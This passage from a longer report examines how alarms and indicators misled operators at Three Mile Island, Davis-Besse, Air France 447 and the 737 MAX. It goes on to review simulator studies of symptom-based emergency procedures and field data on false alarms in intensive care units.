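One of these side problems led to a wrong diagnosis. The water level in one steam generator kept rising after the operators had shut its control valves. They suspected a broken tube, which would let water escape from the reactor loop. A leak there could also explain the water in the sump and the rising pressure in the reactor building. At about 87 minutes they isolated the steam generator, and the pressure in the building dropped a little. As Malone and colleagues observe, this tended to confirm the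 theory, although the open relief valve had caused both the water and the pressure.

This episode suggests that reasoning from several symptoms is not always enough. The operators attributed three odd readings to a single fault, and when they acted on that diagnosis, the next reading moved in the direction they expected. But the change was small, and the leak through the relief valve continued.

At about 6 a.m., Rogers, who represented the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, asked on a conference call whether the backup valve was shut. The operators shut it at 6:22, 142 minutes into the accident, according to the official chronology. Malone and colleagues put it at 138 minutes. The building pressure fell immediately and the pressure in the loop began to climb, a much clearer result than the one from the steam generator.

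Accounts differ on how the crew came to do it. Frederick testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, but also that he and his colleagues could think of nothing else to try. Malone and colleagues report that the operators finally compared the temperature below the relief valve (about 280°F) with the temperature below the neighbouring safety valves (about 220°F). They add that newcomers to the problem made several of the important decisions, including this one. The crew on duty had seen trouble in the steam and feedwater systems before, so they expected it there again and interpreted each new reading accordingly.

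The operators did not turn the injection pumps fully on again until almost an hour after the leak was found. By 6:48, as much as two-thirds of the core may have been out of the water.

### Davis-Besse, eighteen months earlier

The same kind of relief valve had stuck open on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant also supplied by Babcock & Wilcox. A false signal in a system that protects the steam and feedwater lines triggered the event, but NRC records trace the valve fault to a missing relay in the control circuit that should have closed it. Pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 psi in about 21 minutes, according to a separate NRC account.

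Derivan, the shift supervisor that night, recounts in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that his crew also turned off the injection pumps early, for the same reason as the operators at Three Mile Island. All five licensed operators involved thought this was correct. After about twenty minutes, Derivan recognised what was happening, and the crew shut off the leak.

The crew recognized the leak once they stopped trusting the water level reading and asked what could have driven the gauge off its scale while the pressure was so low. Boiling in the loop explained both readings. Even after they had the right diagnosis, Derivan writes, the operators hesitated to restart the injection, because the gauge still showed a high level and they had been trained to act on it.

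Better reasoning only partly explains the better outcome at Davis-Besse. The plant was new and running at about 9% power, so its core had much less heat to lose. Closing the backup valve early mattered a great deal, but the crew also had more time to do it.

Babcock & Wilcox had a chance to correct the pattern both crews had learned. Kelly, one of its engineers, wrote a memo on 1 November 1977 suggesting new guidance, because the Davis-Besse operators had stopped the injection without regard to pressure. A colleague, Walters, replied nine days later that the operators had responded as they had been taught. He assumed that pressure and pressurizer level would move in the same direction during a leak. Derivan argues that neither man had grasped how differently a leak at the top of the pressurizer behaves, and that the manufacturer was therefore emphatically teaching a false pattern. A trainee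 could fail the certification exam for not following it.

Derivan has a stake in this argument because his own crew made the same decision, and he wrote his account more than 35 years later. But the memos were written at the time, and the emergency procedure that Malone and colleagues examined contained the same assumption. About a dozen operators at two plants made the same mistake independently, which is stronger evidence of a problem with their training than one crew's behaviour would be. Derivan also suspects that the official investigations deliberately avoided blaming the manufacturer, but he offers this as his own inference, and it has much less support.

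### Air France 447

The case of Air France flight 447 includes both a successful diagnosis from a group of signals and a misleading alarm. The Airbus A330 disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. For almost two years the investigators had no flight recorders, but they had 24 maintenance messages that the aircraft had sent automatically by satellite in its last minutes.

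The messages showed that the autopilot had disconnected, the automatic control of engine thrust had stopped, and the flight controls had changed to a mode with fewer protections. Any one of these events has many possible causes, but all three systems depend on measured airspeed. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its first interim report that the aircraft's airspeed measurements had become inconsistent with each other. Some of the messages reported such a disagreement more directly, so the bureau had evidence beyond the three systems' shared dependence on airspeed.

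Search teams recovered the recorders from the sea floor in May 2011, and the data supported the inference. Ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes for about a minute at most. The messages had correctly identified this first fault, but they could not show how the pilots had responded to it, and that response turned out to explain most of the crash.

After the autopilot disconnected, the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, meaning that air was meeting the wings at too steep an angle for them to produce enough lift. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The warning software rejected readings from the angle sensors whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots (111 km/h), because the sensors were considered unreliable in such slow air. When the pilot correctly lowered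 the nose, the measured speed rose above the limit and the warning came back.

A pilot who judged each action by the alarm would have wrongly concluded that lowering the nose caused a stall and raising it ended one. The recorders cannot show whether the crew reasoned this way. The BEA found that the crew never identified the stall, even during the long period when the warning was correct, so the alarm's later silence is at most part of the explanation. In its final report in 2012, the BEA recommended reviewing how the warning works at very low measured speeds.

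### One sensor and several alerts on the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a false high reading. A flight-control program called MCAS relied on that sensor alone and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The same reading made the control column shake, the usual warning of a stall, and set off alerts that the captain's and co-pilot's instruments were showing different speeds and altitudes.

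Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and quickly counteract it. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement of the nose but omitted the alerts that a bad sensor would also cause. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board criticised this and recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) make Boeing consider how the combined alerts from a fault would affect pilots' responses. It also recommended that the FAA look for the same omission in other aircraft designs.

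The board also asked for design standards for diagnostic tools that would rank failure indications and present them more clearly to pilots. Such a tool would be close to a codebook in the cockpit. The board based this recommendation on accidents and research on human performance, and had no trial showing that such a tool leads pilots to the right fault more often.

### How alarms mislead

The lamp and the pressurizer gauge at Three Mile Island both measured proxies, things that usually accompany the condition of interest. A proxy is useful while its link to the real condition holds, but a fault can break that link and may itself make the reading look normal. The health checks that miss silent failures in AI services are also proxies. The best remedy is to measure the condition itself.

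More than 100 alarms went off within minutes during the Three Mile Island accident. The control room had over 750 alarm lights, and Malone and colleagues found that nobody had grouped them by function or ranked them by importance. The alarm sounds did not help operators tell a critical alarm from a trivial one or find the light that had come on. Faust, a control room operator, testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." *Can We Ever Escape from Data Overload?* (Woods, Patterson and Roth, 1998) quotes his remark alongside one from a mission controller about the lightning strike on the Apollo 12 spacecraft. Every alarm light came on, and the controller found them "absolutely no help at all" in working out what had gone wrong.

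An alarm flood removes information that a slower sequence would preserve. An operator who sees only the sump alarm knows to look for water, but when a hundred other alarms come on with it, even its place in the order is hard to recover. Malone and colleagues compared the control room with those of two plants from the same period, Calvert Cliffs and Oconee, where some alarms appeared on video screens and others as a single summary light for a whole system. They judged that having fewer alarm lights probably made patterns easier to recognise, but they did not test operators in the three rooms.

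Silence misleads when people take it to mean that all is well. At Three Mile Island, most indicator lights had a single bulb and no means of testing it, so if the relief valve's bulb had burnt out, the valve would have appeared closed even when it was open. The control room had no alarm light for a reactor shutdown or a blocked emergency water supply, and no display to show that the loop had reached boiling conditions. Below 60 knots, the Airbus's stall warning would have been silent with or without a stall, so its silence had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed anyone's estimate of whether the plane was stalled.

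The same reading can also mean different things depending on what came before it. A hot drain pipe is normal just after the relief valve has opened and closed, but a serious sign an hour later. At Three Mile Island, the pressure had sometimes dropped low enough after an ordinary turbine shutdown to start the injection pumps. Operators were therefore used to overriding the automatic injection, and they had been right to do so on those earlier occasions. An alarm with a fixed limit goes off at the same reading regardless of what happened a minute before or what the operators have just done.

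One fault often sets off many alarms, as the bad sensor on the 737 MAX did. A crew that treats each alarm as a separate problem may start several checklists at once, or conclude that much of the aircraft is failing. But such a cluster of alarms was the most useful evidence available to the investigators of Air France 447, because they had the time and engineering drawings to work out which input the affected systems shared.

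### Alarms and attention

Designers seldom know which alarms they can safely remove. Woods and colleagues describe three common views of data overload. If the problem is clutter, designers should put less on the screen. If people have too much to analyse in the time they have, automation should take over part of the work. The third problem, which they consider harder, is that nobody can say in advance which data will be informative, because that depends on what else is happening. The pressurizer level was a good guide to the water in the loop during normal operation, though not during the accident, so a designer simplifying the panel would have kept it.

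They also give an example in which a person did find the important data. In August 1977 a radio telescope in Ohio that was searching for extraterrestrial signals printed out columns of characters. Each column stood for a radio channel, and a new character every 12 seconds gave the signal's strength. A blank meant background level, digits meant stronger signals, and letters continued the scale above 9. An astronomer, Ehman, noticed the sequence 6EQUJ5 in one column and wrote "Wow!" beside it. The signal rose and fell as it would if a fixed source in the sky had passed through the telescope's beam. Ehman could read what others would see as a mass of letters and numbers because he knew what the symbols meant, what a normal page looked like and what he was hoping to find.

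He could also study the printout at leisure, whereas operators, pilots and anaesthetists have to diagnose a process that is still running. They must keep the reactor cool or the patient breathing in the meantime, and their actions change the readings. The crew at Three Mile Island cut the injection to lower the level, but this helped cause the boiling that raised it.

During an emergency, an alarm interrupts an operator who is probably busy with another part of the problem. The operator has to decide whether to stop that work before knowing what the alarm means. Operators can't investigate every alarm and still finish their other work, but if they ignore all of them, they will miss the one that matters.

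People draw each other's attention to problems better than alarm panels do. A colleague can see that a pilot is busy, wait a few seconds, and then point to a gauge and say why it looks odd. Researchers who study control rooms call this directed attention and have used it as a model for better alarms. Under this model, a person should be able to judge at a glance, without dropping the current task, how urgent the alarm is and how it relates to that task. An alarm that is expected after a shutdown should also look different from one that is not. These principles are sensible, but each requires the designer to know which events go together, and in 1979 the reactor's manufacturer was wrong about that.

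### What a case report can establish

After an accident, investigators can often show in detail how an alarm misled people, and one well-documented case is enough to prove that this can happen. At Three Mile Island, they could examine the valve's circuit, compare the recorded pressure with the water level, and ask the operators what they were thinking. The lamp there showed that the valve had been commanded to close, not whether it had closed. On the Airbus, the stall warning stopped while the plane was still stalled.

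Accident reports cover failures, so a reader who learns about alarms only from them will overestimate how often alarms mislead. Nobody investigates the many nights when a lamp goes out to indicate that a valve is shut and the operators are right to believe it. Counting alarms in ordinary service gives a fairer idea of how many are useful.

Knowing the result also distorts people's judgement of the decisions that led to it. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, list this among the basic premises of research on accidents, and add that the quality of a decision is only loosely connected with its outcome. For example, the crews at both reactors cut the injection after seeing the same symptoms, but one crew is famous for it and few people have heard of the other. The book recommends starting an investigation from the mistaken action, because calling it human error doesn't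 explain why it made sense at the time. Malone and colleagues took this approach. They found that Zewe had scored higher than any other operator at the plant in the latest requalification examination, and that simulators, the most effective way to practise diagnosis, took up only 5% of training time.

The earlier table of readings also benefits from hindsight. Someone who knew about the stuck valve chose its five rows, while the vertical panels in the control room held about 1,900 displays. The crew also had to consider the blocked emergency water, trouble elsewhere in the water system and a steam generator that kept filling. The table leaves these out, and none of them pointed to the relief valve. The table also replaces the procedure's faulty description of a leak with one that almost nobody had before the accident.

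Kunder, a technical superintendent who reached the control room about 45 minutes into the accident, noticed the two most important readings. He testified that he had never before seen the pressurizer level so high while the pressure was low, but he could not say what the combination meant. The valve stayed open for more than an hour and a half after he arrived.

An investigator cannot rerun the accident to test whether Kunder's crew would have done better with a better list of symptoms, or to find out how many other crews would have seen the leak. After 1979, the industry responded by writing symptom-based procedures. Researchers also turned to simulators, where they could run the same emergency with one crew after another.

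## Simulator experiments on diagnosis and symptom-based procedures

The crew at Three Mile Island had a written procedure for a loss of coolant, but it was useful only if they already knew that coolant was escaping. With event-based procedures like this one, the operator first identifies the event and then follows the instructions for it, so a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong instructions.

After the accident, the nuclear industry turned to symptom-based procedures, which operators can follow without first diagnosing the fault. Frederick, the operator who had thought the injection excessive, later said that no operator should have to face a situation that an engineer has not analysed in advance. Massaiu (2016) quotes him in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*, a review of experiments at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The Westinghouse Owners Group, which maintains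 the emergency procedures for most of the world's pressurized water reactors, defines diagnosis as directing an operator to the right guideline, so an operator can complete a diagnosis without learning what has broken.

### Protecting the core without naming the event

The new procedures are built around critical safety functions, the few conditions a crew must maintain to keep the reactor safe, such as core cooling. *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program* (Weston, Whitehead and Graves, 1987) lists four critical parameters for LaSalle, an American plant with boiling water reactors. They are reactor power, reactor pressure, the water level in the reactor vessel, and the pressure in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor.

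In a pressurized water reactor, most of the crew works through the main procedure step by step while a technical adviser watches the safety functions on charts called status trees. The charts grade each function by colour and show the crew which problem to deal with first. If a function is graded red or orange, the crew turns to a procedure for restoring it.

If the steam generators stop receiving water, the reactor has no heat sink, meaning nowhere to send its heat, and the crew opens the procedure for a lost heat sink. Following it, they try to restore the flow and briefly open the pressurizer's relief valve to lower the pressure in the reactor loop. If they can't restore the flow, they use a less desirable method, pumping cold water into the loop and letting hot water out. The procedure is the same whether a pump failed or a valve was wrongly closed, so the crew can start before anyone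 knows the cause, much as an AI team might restore an earlier version of a service before looking for the bug. Once water is flowing, the crew returns to the procedure they were following before.

The procedures still contain much diagnosis, but engineers have done it beforehand and built it into the order of the checks. After a reactor shuts down in an emergency, the crew starts with a general procedure that checks the safety systems. At step 19 of the version used at Halden, the crew checks for radiation in the steam system and, if there is any, goes to the procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube. The crew identifies the fault by following these steps, even if nobody in the room has worked it out.

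### Steps that a crew has to interpret

In one step of the procedure for a loss of coolant, operators must determine whether the pressure in every steam generator is stable or rising. Falling pressure suggests a broken steam or feedwater line. But the pressure also falls when the crew is deliberately cooling the plant, and operators are trained to answer "stable or rising" in that case. They therefore need to know why the pressure is falling before they can answer.

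Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, looked for moments like this by filming crews at the training simulators of two nuclear plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant, most with four or five members, went through two emergencies, which gave 38 cases. The researchers separated what the procedure told each crew to do from what the crew did on its own initiative.

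In one emergency, high-pressure water from the reactor loop leaked into a low-pressure cooling system that runs partly outside the containment. A relief valve in that system sent some of the water to a tank inside the containment, which burst and set off radiation alarms there. The early symptoms therefore looked like an ordinary leak inside the containment, and the procedures directed the crews to the instructions for that kind of leak. Later a pipe burst in the auxiliary building next door. The instructions then told the crews to identify and isolate the leak, but did not explain how.

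An alarm for high pressure in the low-pressure system, one of many alarms, had sounded up to 30 seconds before the reactor shut down. Six of the 11 crews did not notice it. The other five all then checked the system's gauges, and four of them soon identified the problem. Of the six crews that missed the alarm, four found the problem only after an instructor, playing a worker in the auxiliary building, phoned with a report or a strong clue. Another found it without the call, by asking where the water in the burst tank could have come from and then searching the printed list of alarms, and the last never found it.

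This is some evidence that a single alarm can be useful. The crews that noticed it had a head start, and in a real plant they might have closed off the leak before the pipe burst. But the alarm helped them because they used it to decide where to look next, and the crew with the printout found it later because they had a symptom they couldn't explain.

By the end, eight of the 11 crews had one explanation for all the symptoms, inside and outside the containment. One had only a vague idea that something was wrong with the cooling system. The other two believed there were two separate leaks. Neither had mentioned that the tank had burst, the event that connected the two sets of symptoms. A crew that misses one reading may therefore infer an extra fault to explain the others.

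Even the complete pattern of symptoms fitted two faults equally well. The researchers had planned a leak through two isolation valves, but water flowing backwards through a series of one-way valves would have produced the same readings and called for a different repair. Seven crews mentioned the isolation valves, but only two checked them. In several runs, the crew closed off the one-way valves instead, and the instructors accepted this and stopped the leak, so those crews saw their diagnosis confirmed.

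The crews at the other plant faced the same kind of leak, which spread into another cooling system. The plant's procedures did include instructions for this, but crews who followed the steps could not always reach them, because their earlier answers led to other parts of the procedures. Some crews noticed that they were repeating the same steps and found another way through the procedures.

The second emergency was a loss of heat sink. Following the procedure, the crews opened the pressurizer's relief valve and closed it again, but it kept leaking while its indicator read closed, as at Three Mile Island. The procedures didn't help with this second fault. Pressure and water level in the loop fell, which the crews could attribute to their own cooling. Most crews eventually recognised that the cooling couldn't explain the whole drop and identified the leak.

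At one of the plants, the crews got the water flowing again and went back to their earlier procedure. Some of its steps would have undone the repair and lost the heat sink a second time. Most crews saw this and skipped those steps. The procedure writers had foreseen the problem and wrote in their background document that operators would need some judgement at this point. At the other plant, the crews had to decide whether to start the emergency injection themselves. The only guidance was a note that they might need to if conditions got worse. Most did not realise they had this choice, and most waited until the readings met a more explicit rule.

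Roth and colleagues conclude that the procedures have greatly reduced operators' need to diagnose and plan in real time, but have not removed it. In every scenario, at least one crew (about one in ten) had difficulty finding the source of the trouble. The researchers designed these scenarios to be hard, so the results show what can happen when procedures don't cover a situation, but not how often that occurs. The study also had no comparison group using event-based procedures, and the crews might well have done worse with those.

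Following a procedure also takes attention away from diagnosis. In an earlier exercise with the same kind of leak, two-person teams of instructors did most of their reasoning when they had little to do in the procedure. A computer program that simulated some of an operator's reasoning, but didn't have to keep up with the procedure in the same way, detected the disturbances sooner and traced their consequences further. Only one team worked on each event, so the result is at most suggestive.

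### A tube rupture with and without its usual sign

On 14 March 1993, a steam generator tube ruptured at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona. Water from the reactor loop is radioactive, so a ruptured tube normally raises the radiation level on the steam side. But the crew reached the step that checks for this twice, and both times the monitors were not in alarm. The operators had learned to follow the procedures strictly and did not go back to the step. They eventually realised what had happened, entered a procedure for restoring a safety function, and used it to get back to a point where they could diagnose the rupture.

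This event inspired an experiment at Halden, where 14 crews from a Swedish plant faced a simulated tube rupture twice, in a plain and a complex version. Lois, Dang and colleagues (2009, *International HRA Empirical Study*) ran it to find out how well specialists can predict operators' mistakes, but it is also a good test of procedures. In the plain version, radiation alarms came on almost at once. In the complex version, a main steam line broke at almost the same time as the tube. The valves on the steam lines closed automatically, as designed, and the experimenters disabled the remaining radiation signals on the steam side. The crews had to identify the damaged steam generator and isolate it.

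| | Plain tube rupture | Tube rupture with a broken steam line and missing radiation signals |
|---|---|---|
| Range of times to isolation | 10 to 21 minutes | 20 to 45 minutes |
| Median time | 15 minutes | About 26 minutes |
| Time limit | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Crews over the limit | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Average time from starting the general procedure to entering the tube rupture procedure | 7 minutes | Almost 21 minutes |
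| Average time for the isolation itself | 5 minutes | 6 minutes |

The last two rows show that most of the delay came in reaching the right procedure, which took the crews about 14 minutes longer. Isolating the steam generator took only about a minute longer. In the plain version, all 14 crews reached the right procedure from step 19 because of the radiation.

When the radiation signals were missing, the best remaining clue was the water level in the damaged steam generator, which rose above the levels in the other two. If the level kept rising after a crew had shut off the feedwater to that generator, the water had to be coming from somewhere else, and a ruptured tube would explain it. The procedures contained a rule for an uncontrolled rise in level, a couple of steps after the radiation check and again on a fold-out page of another procedure. Many crews did not reach the rule or read it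 in time.

At step 21, which several crews reached first, they had to check whether the pressure in the reactor loop was stable or rising. Often the pressure had only just begun to fall. One operator appeared to read the current value rather than the trend, called the pressure stable, and took the crew into the procedure for ending the emergency injection. Six crews entered that procedure. Two of them read the fold-out page carefully and found the rule about the level. The other four went back to the general procedure before they reached the right one.

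Massaiu reports that nine of the 14 crews entered the tube rupture procedure based on their own knowledge, without meeting the written condition for it. At least three of those nine still exceeded the time limit.

Lois and colleagues report that most, perhaps all, of the crews overlooked the effect of the closed valves. With the steam lines shut off, the monitors on them could not detect radiation from a ruptured tube. A normal reading was therefore no evidence against a rupture, but several crews treated it as if it were. One crew could not explain how the level could rise without radiation, and debated for several minutes which procedure to use. Another crew thought the rising level looked like a feedwater leak and sent someone to look for one.

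The experiment thus comes close to comparing diagnosis from one expected sign with diagnosis from several less obvious ones. Crews could manage without the expected sign, radiation, but half of them took longer than their trainers would expect. They also had to deal with a broken steam line, whose symptoms masked those of the failed tube, so the results don't show how much of the delay came from the missing radiation and how much from the steam line.

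The experimenters based the limits on what instructors expect of a crew trying to limit the release of radioactivity and keep the steam generator from filling up, so going over a limit does not mean that the core would have melted. In the complex version, the level gauge of the damaged steam generator read 100% for at least four crews by the time they had isolated it. The results therefore show that a late diagnosis can make the emergency longer and messier, but they leave open whether a crew can protect the core without a diagnosis.

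### Following the text and departing from it

Massaiu describes three views of what emergency procedures are for. On the first view, procedures should give detailed instructions for everything, and if operators have to improvise, someone should rewrite the procedure. On the second, procedures will sometimes be slow or clumsy, but following them exactly will still prevent core damage, while an operator's own idea might cause it. On the third, procedures are a systematic approach that works only if operators understand its purpose and can adapt it.

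The Swedish crews' behaviour surprised many people in the industry, and some attributed it to a relaxed national attitude to procedures. Halden therefore invited five crews from three American plants, where strict adherence is the rule. The crews faced three emergencies in which the written procedures gave little guidance at critical points. They also improvised, some much more than others. One crew searched back and forth through the procedures for permission to switch off heaters that were hindering its response, while crews from other plants switched them off without hesitation.

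In one scenario, coolant leaked at a place that no step in the procedures could isolate. Three of the five crews looked for the leak on their own initiative and tried to stop it. In another, two steam generators had ruptured tubes, and following the text literally led crews to isolate only one. In a third, the reactor lost its heat sink. The two crews that kept most strictly to the text spent 118 and 137 minutes cooling the reactor with the high-pressure injection pumps, compared with 57 to 96 minutes for the others. They were also the only crews to overcool the loop, which can endanger the reactor vessel. Strict crews were not consistently faster at completing the main actions.

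Small differences in how crews read the procedure could also matter. Crews had to send someone to measure radiation in samples from the steam generators. That person then phoned to ask the crew to open the sampling valves, because no sample could flow while they were closed. One crew waited for an instruction in the procedure to open the valves, then forgot and never opened them, so they missed a chance to correct their diagnosis.

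These results favour the third view, but less strongly than they seem to. The experimenters designed the scenarios so that reading the procedures literally would fail at critical points. The crews also chose how strictly to follow the procedures. Massaiu notes that less proficient crews tend to follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them, so strictness may partly be a sign that a crew is in difficulty rather than the cause. A fairer test would assign crews at random to strict or flexible rules and include ordinary emergencies, in which improvising can only do harm.

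A later study with six Swedish crews gives a better idea of the risk of departing from procedures. The researchers counted every deliberate action that the current procedure step did not call for and judged its effect on the plant. About 60% of these actions had positive consequences. Crews that improvised more did not perform better overall, but crews whose improvisations tended to succeed did. Bad decisions came mostly from gaps in engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in unusual conditions. The second view is right that an operator who departs from the procedure without a good diagnosis may well make matters worse.

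### Holding on to the first explanation

A person makes a fixation error by keeping one explanation after the readings have begun to contradict it. Operators at Three Mile Island, for example, kept believing that the loop held too much water. Many first explanations are right, so the remedy can't simply be to distrust them.

About 21 minutes into the simulation, someone in one of the slower Halden crews mentioned a tube rupture, but nobody acted on it. An operator tried to shut the steam lines about four minutes later, but they had already closed automatically at the start. A worker then reported that steam in the turbine building was clearing, and the pressure in the reactor loop was rising. From these two signs, the crew concluded, with good reason, that a steam line had broken and that they had now isolated it. A steam line had broken, but the crew's explanation did not account for the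 rising water in one steam generator. When the supervisor ordered the tube rupture procedure at nearly 31 minutes, the reactor operator still hesitated.

In the experiment with the low-pressure cooling system, five of the 11 crews began with a rather implausible explanation, and three of those five later found a better one. In all three, a different person proposed the better explanation. This also happened in one of the Halden crews, where the reactor operator wanted to end the injection until his assistant suggested a ruptured tube. Three crews is a very small sample, but newcomers played a similar part at Three Mile Island.

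After 1979, the industry added a technical adviser to the control room to give an independent view. According to Massaiu, advisers in simulated emergencies often help the crew follow the procedures instead. An adviser who reads the same steps as the crew is likely to make the same mistakes.

### How false alarms change the next response

These emergencies all involved a real problem, but on ordinary days many alarms are false, and responding to them affects how operators treat the next one. Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means getting on with other work when it is silent. False alarms should weaken compliance, while missed events should weaken reliance.

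*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested this with student pilots. As a stand-in for flying, they used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a box. They also watched a small map of nearby aircraft, where a new aircraft appeared every ten seconds. An alert warned them if it predicted that an aircraft would come within three miles, and they then clicked on the one they judged to be a threat. The alert was right about 75% of the time, and the pilots knew it made mistakes.

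Twelve pilots used a version that made ten false alarms and ten misses among 80 aircraft. Another 12 used a more sensitive version with 16 false alarms and only four misses. The second group did better on the whole, which is evidence against false alarms doing serious damage. Their error on the joystick task was about 11% lower, which fits the idea that they trusted the system when there was no alarm and looked at the map less. They also told real conflicts from harmless passes much more accurately, scoring 3.38 against the first group's 1.89 on a standard measure where guessing scores zero.

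The cry-wolf effect was small. Pilots with the more sensitive alert responded about a second later when the joystick task was easy, but response times did not differ significantly overall. When the alert was a plain on-off one, they complied with it more than pilots with the less sensitive alert did. A slower response may have helped, because each aircraft's path became clearer with time. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the large gain in accuracy, and since the two groups took part in separate experiments, some unnoticed difference between them may have contributed.

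The experiment supports making an alarm somewhat oversensitive, but it provides little evidence about alarms that are nearly always false. About half the aircraft were real threats, so around 70% of the sensitive version's alerts were true. The researchers warn that the cry-wolf effect may be much stronger when real threats are rare.

They also tried an alert with a middle level, amber or a spoken "traffic", for cases that were hard to judge. It brought no general benefit, though it had seemed likely to help by letting pilots leave the less serious alerts until later. In the first experiment, the pilots' error on the joystick task rose by about 7% with it. Earlier experiments by others had found some advantage in alarms of this kind, so the question is open. Adding a grade of confidence to one alarm is also different from giving people a second, independent reading. The pilots already had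 such a reading in the map, and their judgements were more accurate than the alert's.

### What simulators leave out

Crews in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. Roth and colleagues told their crews that the study was about responding to challenging emergencies. In four of the 11 crews that faced the first leak, at least one member already knew the scenario and had to stay passive. Real operators face an emergency after a long, uneventful shift, and must first accept that an abnormal reading isn't just caused by another faulty gauge.

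Crews are also better rehearsed for some faults than for others. The Swedish crews practised a tube rupture twice a year and said they knew the simple version very well. Most had trained for every part of the complex version, but not always in combination. Simulator training usually covers about the first hour of an emergency, when the written guidance is most detailed. The American crews at Halden worked through longer scenarios and found the procedures harder to apply as time went on, even though no new faults had appeared.

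A simulator never exactly matches the crew's own plant. At Halden, operators could close a certain steam valve from the control room, but at their own plant someone had to close it by hand, and some crews lost time because of the difference. Observers can also miss what operators notice. Roth and colleagues could count a symptom as noticed only if somebody mentioned it, so an operator who saw the crucial alarm and said nothing would appear to have missed it.

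Experts are poor at judging how hard a scenario will be. At the LaSalle simulator, Weston and colleagues asked instructors and operators to rate how difficult it would be to recognise various problems and decide what to do. The ratings were inconsistent with each other and had little or no relation to the time that crews took, so the team used measured times instead. A designer who wants to know whether a fault is easy to diagnose therefore has to test it on a crew.

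Few crews are available for such trials. Seven of the 14 crews at Halden exceeded the limit in the complex version, but with so small a sample, the true share among similar crews could be anywhere from about 23% to 77%. All 14 also came from one plant. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* reanalyzes workload studies at an NRC test facility, one with 71 students and another with only 18 operators, and proposes using students as stand-ins for operators. Students may be adequate for measuring workload, but they have not spent years learning which readings normally go together.

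## Field measurements from hospitals, process plants and cloud services

Hospitals record the vital signs of thousands of patients in ordinary care and what happened to each patient afterwards. Researchers can use these records to test whether several readings together give a better warning than one, on a much larger scale than in any simulator study.

### Alarms in intensive care

In March 2013 the medical centre of the University of California, San Francisco, stored every alarm from the bedside monitors in its five adult intensive care units. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients in those 31 days. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two patients would have heard an alarm about every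 four minutes.

Four nurses with doctoral training then checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six kinds. They compared each alarm with the stored heart tracings and, where necessary, with blood pressure and oxygen readings. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. The share was lowest, at 32%, for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, and highest, at 97%, for one type of slow rhythm. Of the alarms indicating that the heart had stopped, 67% were false. Other studies of patient monitors have found false-alarm shares between 86% and 99.5%, according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*.

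The result holds even though one patient produced 45% of the alarms that the nurses checked. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms must have been false too. A more serious limit is that the nurses checked only alarms, so the study gives no count of the dangerous rhythms that the monitors missed.

A true alarm may not call for action either. The nurses confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers. Of these, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, so Drew and colleagues reject waiting 30 seconds before sounding the alarm. Waiting ten seconds would have removed 85% of these true alarms and kept all 12.

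Some of the needless alarms came from limits that did not suit the patient. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat had an average pulse of 130 to 135 beats per minute, and the hospital's standard alarm limit was 130. The staff already knew about the condition, but nobody changed the limit, and the monitor raised an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

Only about 11% of the checked alarms were true, compared with about 70% of the more sensitive alerts in the cockpit experiment. Drew and colleagues also describe a 2010 death at another hospital. Several low-heart-rate alarms went off before the patient's cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue, in which staff stop noticing alarms because there are so many, had contributed to the death. This single case doesn't show how often alarm fatigue contributes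 to deaths.

### What the other leads showed

A heart monitor of this kind has five electrodes on the patient's body. It combines their signals in different ways to produce seven tracings of the same heartbeat, called leads. The bedside screens displayed two of the seven leads.

The heartbeat was visible in at least one of the seven leads in 91% of the monitor's false reports of a stopped heart and 94% of its false reports of a three-second pause. The patient with thousands of false alarms had weak signals in the limb leads but an adequate one in the chest lead. The monitor had readings that contradicted most of these alarms, but its software did not make full use of them.

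The pattern across the leads can also show which electrode is causing the trouble. In one false alarm, six of the seven leads showed what looked like a deadly rhythm, while lead III, the only one that does not use the right-arm electrode, showed a normal heartbeat. Drew and colleagues concluded that a right-handed patient was probably doing something like brushing their teeth. In another case only lead II stayed clean, which pointed to a failing electrode on the left arm. The same reasoning gives a small codebook that matches patterns of affected leads to electrodes.

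| The only clean lead | Electrodes it uses | Probable source of the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| I | Right arm and left arm | Left leg |
| II | Right arm and left leg | Left arm |
| III | Left arm and left leg | Right arm |

In every row, the lead with the normal reading identifies the source. A nurse who looked only at the abnormal leads would see much the same jagged line in all three cases. The bedside screen often didn't show the normal lead, so a nurse would have had to print all seven leads to find it.

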